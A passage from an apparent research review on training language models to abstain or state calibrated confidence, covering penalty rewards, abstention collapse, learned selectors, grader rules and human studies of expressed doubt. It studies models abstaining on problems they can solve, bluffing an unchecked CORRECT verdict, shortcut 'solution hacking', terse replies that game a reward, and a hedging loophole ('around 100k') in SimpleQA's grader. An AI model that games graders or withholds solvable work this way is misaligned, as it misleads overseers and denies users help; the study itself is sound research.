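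Training the model to be cautious reduced its accuracy only slightly. With a target of zero, which requires an answer to every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after training on correctness alone. A 30-billion-parameter model got about 64% right after either kind of training.

On AIME problems, He and colleagues varied the target in steps of one percentage point, up to 95%. Selective accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, and as the target rose, wrong answers declined much faster than right ones. When they let the larger model write up to four times as much, its accuracy on AIME rose from 27% to 39%. On other mathematics problems, it also abstained less at the 90% target, as a model should if extra work makes it more reliable.

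Results were much worse on factual recall. He and colleagues score each model 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, then average over targets t from 0 to 90%. Over all eight benchmarks, the smaller RLEC model earned 21 points per 100 questions, against 17 for the model trained on correctness alone. But it scored −11 on SimpleQA Verified and −5 on AA-Omniscience, below the 0 it would have earned by abstaining every time. One likely reason is that its training questions gave it little practice in judging whether it remembered an isolated fact.

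### How much of the explanation holds up

Removing the division has the clearest support of the three changes. When He and colleagues put it back and changed nothing else, the model again abstained equally often at every target. The gradual increase in b matters less. With b fixed at 0, abstention rates differed between targets early in training but swung widely. With b fixed at 0.5 they differed only late in training, and with b fixed at 1 they never did. By the end of training, the models with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 scored slightly higher than the one with the gradual increase, although they were less accurate on AIME. Each setting was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

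The division also can't explain every failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that omits it, and their single model still responded only weakly to the stated penalty. This may be partly because the unpenalized model solved 88% of the MATH problems, so most groups probably contained only right answers and gave no information about when to abstain. They also trained for only 150 updates, whereas one of He and colleagues' runs needed about 400 to separate the targets.

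Shrinking the scores too early can also hide the threshold. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues left out the division but used scores of 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer from the start, which is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. A right answer then scores 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold, so when no reply in a group abstains, the model gets the same training signal at a threshold of 60% as at 90%.

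When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the model trained with a reward that changed with the threshold answered 2.0 percentage points fewer TriviaQA questions. A control model that saw the same prompts, but whose reward always used a threshold of 75%, answered 2.2 points fewer. The small drop therefore came from the wording of the prompt and not from the changing reward.

### A separate judge of the answers

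A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with teaching the model to abstain, using Qwen3-14B. To train the second component, they collected four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and labelled each answer right or wrong. The component, called a selector, is an add-on to the same model and learned to predict the label from the question and the answer. After a calibration step on 500 other questions, the system shows an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

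The researchers used a simpler filter as a baseline. They asked the untrained model whether its own answer was true and converted the probability of "True" into a calibrated estimate. They also trained the answering model in four ways, which differed in the number of replies compared at a time, the number of thresholds used for each question, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold.

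The table averages results for thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the answering models had not seen in training. NQ-Open is a second set of short factual questions. Points are on the scale of 1 − t, 0 and −t.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: points per 100 | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: points per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
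| Threshold in prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best of the four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter and made fewer errors, though nearly all of the increase in coverage came at the 85% threshold. There, the filter showed only 2 of the 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21% of them, with an error rate of 11%. At the 65% threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, with an error rate among those answers of 23% for the filter and 16% for the selector.

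The selector did better because it ranked answers more accurately. Given one right and one wrong TriviaQA answer chosen at random, it scores the right one higher 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the simple filter. Recalibrating the filter with the selector's 8,000 labelled answers made no difference, because recalibration changes the filter's probabilities but not its ranking of the answers.

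All four trained versions of the answering model lost far fewer points than the untrained model did with prompting alone. But none matched the simple filter on TriviaQA, and the differences between the four were inconsistent. For example, making the reward follow the stated threshold raised the score in two of three training runs and lowered it in the third.

The comparison was uneven. Each answering model trained on 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector, and wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, which left no room for extended reasoning. Even so, the twelve runs took about 24 hours, compared with two hours for three selectors. The result shows that a selector can be the better choice when compute is limited, but longer training with RLEC's reward might still overtake it.

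On NQ-Open, the selector still beat the simple filter on average but did worse than always abstaining. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it showed were wrong, although the limit was meant to be 15%. Terven and colleagues had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, and its estimates did not carry over to the new questions.

Strict grading explains part of that shortfall. A program counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer after minor clean-up. A reviewer who checked 150 replies with the help of ChatGPT found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged and raised its NQ-Open score from −1.2 to −0.4 points per 100 questions. That score is too close to zero to tell whether answering was better or worse than always abstaining.

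## Training experiments in which models give up, and rewards for doing the work

Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model abstained almost every time at a penalty of 10. This may have been sensible, because a model that is right half the time will rarely be 91% sure of an answer. But training with a penalty can also make a model abstain on problems that it can solve every time. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model's accuracy before training roughly predicts when this happens.

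### One break-even penalty for the whole model

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems, and 70.1% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, answering every problem earns the same average score as abstaining on every problem when L is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3.

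| Penalty | Multiple of break-even | Threshold | Runs | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | Abstains on 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | Abstains on 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | Answers 94% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | 2 | Abstains on at least 99% |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. Abstaining on everything scores zero, which beats the −2.1 points per problem that the original model would get by answering everything. Answering only the problems it reliably solves would have scored more than either, but the model did not learn to do this. Below the break-even penalty, the model instead answered too often, still answering most problems on which its chance of being right had been below the threshold.

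Mohamadi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Coverage fell much faster on MedMCQA than on MATH as the penalty rose. Judging by the accuracy of their unpenalized models, the break-even penalty was only 1 on MedMCQA, compared with about 7.8 on MATH.

### How "I don't know" spreads from hard problems to easy ones

Suppose a model always solves the easy half of its problems and has a 40% chance of solving each of the hard ones, so it is right 70% of the time. With a penalty of 9.4 points for a wrong answer, answering a hard problem earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 × 9.4, or about −5.2 points, while "I don't know" earns zero. In groups that contain both kinds of reply, "I don't know" tends to score above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely.

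On an easy problem, all eight replies are correct at first, so the group doesn't reinforce answering. But the updates from hard problems change weights that the model also uses on easy ones, so "I don't know" starts to appear there too. The groups on easy problems then reinforce answering, but only weakly, because answering an easy problem is only 1 point better than abstaining, whereas answering a hard one is 5.2 points worse. If updates carry over fully between the two kinds of problem, the model drifts towards abstaining on both.

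Once all eight replies in a group are "I don't know", the model learns nothing more from that problem, even if it could solve it. In the two runs at the highest penalty, the training samples contained no answers by step 80. At a penalty of 0.6, by contrast, answering even a hard problem in this example earns 0.04 points on average, so both kinds of problem push the model towards answering.

The example is invented, and the carry-over in it needs evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure carry-over in the mathematics runs. In models for two other tasks, they estimated that an update on one kind of item moved the model's verdict on the other kind roughly 90–100% as far as it moved the verdict on the same kind.

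Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They prove that a simplified learner can collapse into abstention only if answering everything would lose points on average, which is the same break-even condition, and only if questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer. If training could adjust each question separately, nearly every question would end up on the correct side of the threshold. In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, ten training steps were enough to make the model stop answering questions it could still solve.

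### A verdict that pays without a check

"I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward, while an answer earns one only if it passes a check. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that the same competition arises whenever one verdict is rewarded without being checked, and they demonstrate it with a task in which a model judges code. The model sees a short Python function and its specification. It can reply CORRECT, or reply BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails.

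In one case, a function should return a given term of an arithmetic progression, but the bug replaces n − 1 with n − 2. With a first term of 1 and a difference of 2, the fifth term comes out as 7 instead of 9. A model can prove that the function has a bug by supplying those inputs, because a program can run the function and compare the results. An answer of CORRECT cannot be proved this way, however many tests the function passes.

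The reward gives 0.3 points for CORRECT on any program, so a model can safely bluff on a buggy one. (The researchers had hidden tests that would expose the bluff, but they left them out of the reward to imitate bugs that tests miss.) A valid counterexample earns an amount that varies by run, and an invalid one earns nothing. Before training, 73.5% of the counterexamples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model were valid, so a valid one must earn at least 0.41 points for counterexamples to match the bluff on average.

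The table gives the results for this model. The reward ratio is the average reward for attempting a counterexample on a buggy program, at the model's original success rate, divided by the reward for answering CORRECT. Before training, the model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

| Pay ratio | Buggy programs called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs called buggy, step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
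|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio just below 1, the model ended up giving the unchecked verdict every time. At 1.25, bug reports first fell to zero and then recovered. The early fall came from the correct programs in the training set, because training reinforced the reply CORRECT on them. When the researchers removed those programs and kept the ratio at 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy by step 10. By step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

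Raising the reward for counterexamples too far also does harm. At a ratio of 3, the model called fewer than half of the correct programs correct, even though a false bug report received no reward. Training updates from the buggy programs had affected its answers on the correct ones. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 74% to 52% on the same measure at that ratio. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted from measurements before training that the harm would start at a ratio of about 2.2. The runs at 2 and 3 are consistent with this prediction but don't show exactly where the harm starts, and each setting had only one run.

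### Pay for valid work against pay by lottery

In the mathematics run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model kept answering even though its original accuracy was too low to break even. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered had passed the 75% it needed. Skipping hard problems can't fully explain the rise, because accuracy also climbed from 71% to 79% in a run where the model hardly ever abstained. A model that starts slightly below break-even can apparently keep answering if it improves at the task quickly enough.

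To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared rewards for valid work with rewards given by lottery. In their logic task, the model receives facts and if-then rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. If it answers that the goal does not follow, it must list everything that does, and a program checks the list. Answering that the goal follows earns 0.6 points even without a valid proof, so this answer corresponds to CORRECT.

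Under the lottery, the verdict "does not follow" earned its reward at random, with a 77% chance, whether or not the list was valid. That was the model's success rate before training, so the lottery and the checked reward gave the same average at the start. Only the checked reward's average increased as the lists improved.

At a reward ratio of 0.95, the model's correct "does not follow" verdicts first became much rarer in all four runs with the checker, but by step 160 they had recovered to 68–85% of the cases that called for them. In all four lottery runs they fell to 1% or less. The share of valid lists in the checked runs had risen to 86–87%, above the roughly 81% the model needed at this reward ratio. Across nine matched pairs of runs below break-even, five checked runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

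The rescue works only in a narrow range, since checked runs at a ratio of 0.8 also collapsed. Above break-even, lottery runs avoided collapse too, but their lists did not improve, so random rewards can keep a model trying without making its work better. The mathematics runs had no lottery control, so the explanation for them rests on the rise in accuracy and the similarity between the tasks.

A collapsed model may still be able to tell the cases apart. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the logic model's internal activations. In the collapsed versions, the same classifier still ranked a goal that follows above one that doesn't 92–99% of the time.

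### Generous pay first, a cut later

These results suggest rewarding checked work generously until the model improves, then lowering the reward. On a harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof or list, which raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to a lower reward, with a reward ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model gave the correct "does not follow" verdict at least 67% of the time throughout and ended at 78–82%. The original model, trained with the lower reward from the start, fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

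The check also mattered during the generous phase. On the easier version, a model that spent this phase under the lottery dropped to 29% after the cut, then recovered to 83%. After a generous phase with the checker, the model never fell below 89%. Each result comes from a single run.

The equivalent for a penalty on wrong answers would be to start with a low L and raise it as accuracy improves. At an accuracy of 79%, the break-even penalty is about 3.8 instead of 2.3. The researchers tested their schedule only on the logic task, but they cite a related method called KARL. Its developers found that a fixed reward caused too much abstention early on, which then persisted, so they separated exploration from learning when to abstain.

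### Making lost successes count for more

Another approach changes what training maximizes. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a small network that navigates a maze. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, hitting a wall or running out of time earns nothing, and reaching a safe square, which is easy, earns a fixed credit equal to the threshold t. The safe square stands for "I don't know".

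With a credit of 0.1, the network almost stopped using the safe square. With 0.2, it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving, and with 0.3 or more it always went to the safe square. The researchers saw useful behaviour emerge when the credit was below the network's current success rate, which is again the break-even condition.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − t) × log(chance of success) + t × log(1 − chance of error)

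Under an ordinary reward, a fall in the chance of success from 2% to 1% lowers the average reward by only a hundredth of a point. Under the logarithm, the same fall lowers the reward as much as a fall from 40% to 20% would, so the incentive to keep solving problems doesn't fade as successes become rare. The method still needs at least one success among the sampled replies to have something to reinforce.

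The formula also changes the best policy. If an attempt at a question succeeds with probability q, and q is below t, the model maximizes the objective by attempting that question with probability (1 − t)/(1 − q). With t at 80% and q at 40%, it should try one time in three, whereas under the ordinary threshold rule it should never try. GracefulRL thus allows some extra guessing so that the model keeps attempting such questions.

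On AIME contest problems, the most cautious setting, with t at 80%, reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. If the model trained on correctness alone answered every problem, the cautious model would have given about 18 right answers and 9 wrong ones per 100 problems. Two thirds of its answers would then be right, which is below the 80% target but far above the other model's one in five.

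Arora and colleagues also published extracts from the models' reasoning. On a coin-counting problem, a GracefulRL model wrote that it needed a precise count, expressed doubt that it could finish "manually within the time allowed" and abstained. On a geometry problem, a model trained on correctness alone also mentioned time constraints, but guessed 1. Both models stopped working before they had an answer, and the reward affected what they did next. The small loss of right answers suggests that the models could have solved few of the problems they abandoned.

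### Why a limit on drift may not prevent a collapse

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows when the trained model often gives replies that the original rarely gave. This penalty might seem to prevent a model that used to answer nearly everything from ceasing to answer.

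Che and colleagues show that the KL term takes away little reward when a model always abstains. If the original model abstains with probability a, the KL divergence of always abstaining is log(1/a), which is 3.9 for an original that abstains 2% of the time. The coefficient on the KL term in the mathematics runs was 0.001, so always abstaining would lose only about 0.004 points per problem. At a penalty of 9.4, answering everything would lose 2.1 points.

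A larger coefficient penalizes silence more heavily, but the pull back towards the original model weakens as the model answers less often. If P is the chance of answering, both the reward's push and the drift penalty's pull contain the factor P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is one half and about 0.01 when P is 1%, so neither force moves the model much when it almost never answers. The proofs cover simplified learners, not standard language models, and a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did eventually start to recover.

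Like Wu, Liu and colleagues, they recommend training the model to state its confidence instead of abstaining, and leaving abstention to a program.

### Confidence rewards that pay for "Unknown"

Scoring confidence can also teach a model to give up if the confidence score has too much weight. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and loses k times the squared error of its stated confidence, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If it has a chance p of being right and says so, it expects

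p − kp(1 − p)

The model can also reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which counts as wrong but scores zero. With k = 1, a model that answers and honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so trying always scores at least as well as "Unknown". With k = 2, it earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half, so "Unknown" scores higher.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both weights. For one dataset, they took HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied documents, and removed two documents per question at random. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

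| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With confidence, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With confidence, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the weight removed about half of the right answers on hard questions but only a sixth on easy ones, as the formula would suggest. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with k = 2, compared with 38–51% with k = 1. On another mathematics set, BigMath, the higher weight did almost no harm, even on problems the model solved only a third of the time. Rewarding a model for giving up therefore doesn't always train it to do so.

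### Paying "I don't know" as much as a right answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave full credit for "I don't know" and still got a model that answered many questions. Under the threshold formula, such a reward should make a model abstain whenever it is uncertain, because t is 100% when abstaining earns as much as a right answer. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), retrieves web pages and uses a second language model to check whether the reply contradicts them. A reply without contradictions earns 1 point, and any other reply earns nothing.

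The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The shares of right answers, and the original model's abstentions, are calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Original | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 20.2% |
| PopQA | Binary RAR | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA | Original | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 48.2% |
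| GPQA | Binary RAR | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 48.8% |

On PopQA, training removed 44 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about 2 right ones. The last column comes from a separate test that did not allow abstention, and it shows that the model had not forgotten the answers it withheld.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how far the model can drift from the original. In theory, the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that depends only on the reply's reward. Right answers and "I don't know" get the same reward, so they keep their original ratio while wrong answers nearly vanish. If the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 30% and abstains 10%, the trained model would answer correctly about 86% of the time and abstain about 14%. If the original model never answers a question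 correctly but has some chance of abstaining, the trained model would end up abstaining.

This calculation treats each question separately, but learning to abstain on one question can make a model abstain on others. Under a penalty, right answers score more than "I don't know", which counteracts this spread. Binary RAR doesn't give right answers that advantage, so it relies on the drift limit alone to preserve them. The researchers also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which may have contributed to the good results.

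In their own comparison of drift limits, the model trained with a coefficient of 0.001 earned its reward with very short, uninformative replies, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. They don't state which model they used for the comparison, and their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem.

In longer texts, most of the claims that the model left out under the all-or-nothing rule, Binary RAR, were false. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 factual claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. An alternative reward, based on the share of claims that the sources supported, encouraged safe, general statements. With that reward, the model's helpfulness score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares replies, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With Binary RAR, it was 53.9.

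### Right answers without the expected reasoning

Rewarding final answers can also encourage models to reach correct answers with too little work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to science and mathematics problems for what they call solution hacking, in which the model finds the answer by numerical search, partial enumeration or guessing and skips the derivation the problem is meant to test. Their definition does not count ruling out listed answer options as hacking.

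A panel of language models found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. On the two harder levels together, shortcuts produced 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers and 44% of those from GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. The panel agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts confirmed, so the true rates are probably higher.

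Some of these shortcuts are hard to call faults. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so checking the product proves the answer correct, and a user who wanted the primes would be well served. If the model instead guesses an answer and checks it against only one of several conditions, the answer may still be wrong, because other candidates may satisfy that condition too.

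The researchers then told three leading models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they could not solve a problem rigorously. On a set of hard problems, the strictest prompts cut the share of shortcut solutions from 22.3% to 6.9% and raised abstentions from zero to 22.5%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of right answers with a proper derivation fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost score had therefore come from shortcuts, but the models also gave up on some problems that they could have solved properly. On medium-difficulty mathematics, where the models could more often find a derivation, one version of the prompt raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.

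The study involved no training, so it doesn't show that rewards for final answers cause the shortcuts. Still, a reward that compares only the final answer with a reference would reinforce a lucky search as strongly as a full derivation.

Where a program can check the work, rewarding only verified work avoids this. In the generous phase on the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded either verdict only if it came with a valid proof or list, and the models gave the correct "does not follow" verdict 90–99.5% of the time throughout. The same rule would never reward a verdict of CORRECT on the code task, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a compromise by Deng and colleagues, who give a judge little reward for rejecting a program unless the judge supplies a counterexample that holds up when the program runs. Deng and colleagues found that a judge rewarded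 only for its verdict tends to pick the more common verdict without testing the program.

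## Hedged answers and stated confidence: how graders and people treat them

An unsure model can also hedge instead of answering outright or saying "I don't know". The grader's reading of a hedge determines whether it improves the model's score, but its usefulness depends on what people do with it. A stated probability is the easiest hedge to reward, because a formula can compare it with how often the answers are right.

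### One question, four hedges

Suppose a question asks for a novelist's birthday, and the right answer is 12 October. An unsure model can give a vaguer answer, name several dates, add words of doubt to one date, or state a probability. Wei and colleagues published the full instructions that SimpleQA's grader follows, with examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. Applied to the birthday, they imply these grades:

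| Reply | Type of hedge | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "In autumn" | Vaguer answer | Not attempted |
| "In spring" | Vaguer answer | Incorrect |
| "12 October or 3 November" | Several candidates | Incorrect |
| "I'm not sure, but I think 12 October" | Words of doubt | Correct |
| "I'm not sure, but I think 3 November" | Words of doubt | Incorrect |
| "12 October, 60% confident" | Stated probability | Correct |

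The instructions contain no example of a stated probability, but they permit hedging around a complete right answer, so adding a probability to one should not change its grade. Wei and colleagues measured stated confidence with a separate prompt that asked for a best guess and a percentage. Answers with higher percentages were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right.

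Under these rules, words of doubt don't affect the score. A model that begins every reply with "I'm not sure" scores as well as one that never says it, so the rules don't reward saving the phrase for uncertain answers.

Vague wording, by contrast, can get a wrong answer graded as not attempted instead of incorrect. One example in the instructions asks how many citations a paper has, and the right answer is 120,000. The reply "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. "Around 120k" would presumably be correct, since it contains the right number. If so, adding "around" protects a model against near misses without lowering its score for right answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving the right number, and a correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses 1 and an unattempted question scores 0. A plain answer loses 0.2 points on average. If all the model's wrong numbers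 are close enough to count as not attempted, adding "around" raises the average to a gain of 0.4. About 15% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers. This loophole is an inference from the wording of the instructions, and it matters only if errors lose points.

Admitting a gap can also change a grade from incorrect to not attempted. "Malia" alone is an incorrect answer to the question about Obama's children, but a reply that names Malia and admits to being unsure about the other child counts as not attempted.

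Other researchers have reused or rewritten these instructions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) keeps the rule that a hedged wrong statement is incorrect and also applies it to NQ-Open. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt that grades incomplete answers as incorrect and answers too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. The reply that names only Malia and admits to not knowing the rest could fit either description. SimpleQA scores from different graders may therefore not be comparable for models that hedge often.

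### Judges that mark down doubt

A language model acting as a judge may also react to expressions of doubt in unintended ways. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's New Bing. Human annotators had marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers added common phrases expressing confidence or doubt without changing the answers, then asked five models to judge whether each version was correct.

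The table covers two of the judges and GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Wording of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 95.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Confident | 90.1% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Doubtful | 47.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 94.8% | 32.1% |
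| Llama 3 70B | Confident | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | Doubtful | 91.8% | 23.8% |

With the smaller judge, hedged right answers lost about half of the credit they deserved, and hedged wrong answers lost most of the credit they had received by mistake. Hedging led the larger judge to accept only about four of the 156 wrong answers it had rejected when they were stated plainly, and it led the smaller judge to accept none.

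Both judges accept hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the smaller judge accepts it about 74% of the time when it is stated plainly and 30% when it is hedged. For the larger judge, the figures are 63% and 58%. A model trained on these verdicts would therefore get the most credit by never hedging, however low its chance of being right.

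All five judges, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to such phrases, though larger models were less so. In a separate test, adding doubt to a stronger model's answers made judges switch to a weaker model's answers in over 30% of cases. Human judges were not swayed. The model judges date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Does doubt help people decide?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affect people's decisions in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the questions correctly. One of these groups saw plain replies. In the other two, half of the replies began with an expression of doubt, which was personal for one group ("I'm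 not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Wish to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| Personal doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

When the AI expressed doubt in personal terms, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal expressions of doubt made no statistically significant difference compared with plain replies.

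Kim and colleagues chose at random which replies expressed doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate which replies were wrong. It could help only by making people more careful in general. When a reply expressed personal doubt, 57% of people said they had based their answer on it, compared with 73% when it didn't, and more of them searched the internet. But their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of reply. Extra care helped because the AI was wrong half the time, and people without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it. If an AI were right 95% of the time, doubt placed at random might do more harm than good.

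Doubt should be more useful when it reflects how likely the model is to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The internal probabilities thus contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

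In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their length varied. People's estimates rose with the confidence expressed, as intended, but they also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the people's estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This reanalysis used the same data, so it estimates the benefit of matching the wording to the model's probability but doesn't test it on new participants.

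A good estimate of reliability doesn't give people a better answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. Warnings may help more when people can check the answer, as they could in the medical experiment.

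The way a model's uncertainty is shown can also affect how often people agree with it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four conditions that showed people a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Average confidence in the model's replies was similar in all four, between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. But people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the AI more often, even though a warning is usually meant to make people agree less.

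### The preference for confident answers

Kim and colleagues' last column is relevant to the objection that people may abandon a chatbot that often admits uncertainty. The group that saw personal doubt made better decisions but was less willing to use the system. A developer who optimized for that willingness would remove the phrase that helped people decide better. The impersonal version did not reduce willingness, but it improved accuracy too little to be statistically significant. Participants stated their intentions after eight questions with an unusually unreliable AI, so the results can't be used to predict how many users would leave a real product.

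Training on human preferences may also push models to sound confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, favour replies with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. Training a chatbot to score well with such a reward model makes it overconfident. The paper proposed two remedies. PPO-M trains the reward model so that its scores for confidence match the quality of the reply. PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores while the chatbot trains. Both reduced calibration error and preserved accuracy.

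A reward model's bias doesn't prove that the people whose ratings trained it share that bias. The human judges who ignored words of doubt were checking answers for correctness, not choosing the more appealing reply. But the bias matters wherever it comes from. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty and that people then rely too much on wrong answers.

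### How to pay for an honest number

People often find phrases more intuitive than probabilities, but a number is easier to reward. Confidence-based marking in medical exams did this with three levels. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced a version for language models with a continuous scale, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. This is the reward that Tan and colleagues tested with k = 1, a point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence:

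- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the model states the true chance that its answer is right, and any other number lowers the average reward. If that chance is 60% but the model states 90%, it loses 0.09 points on average. A model that states the true chance earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

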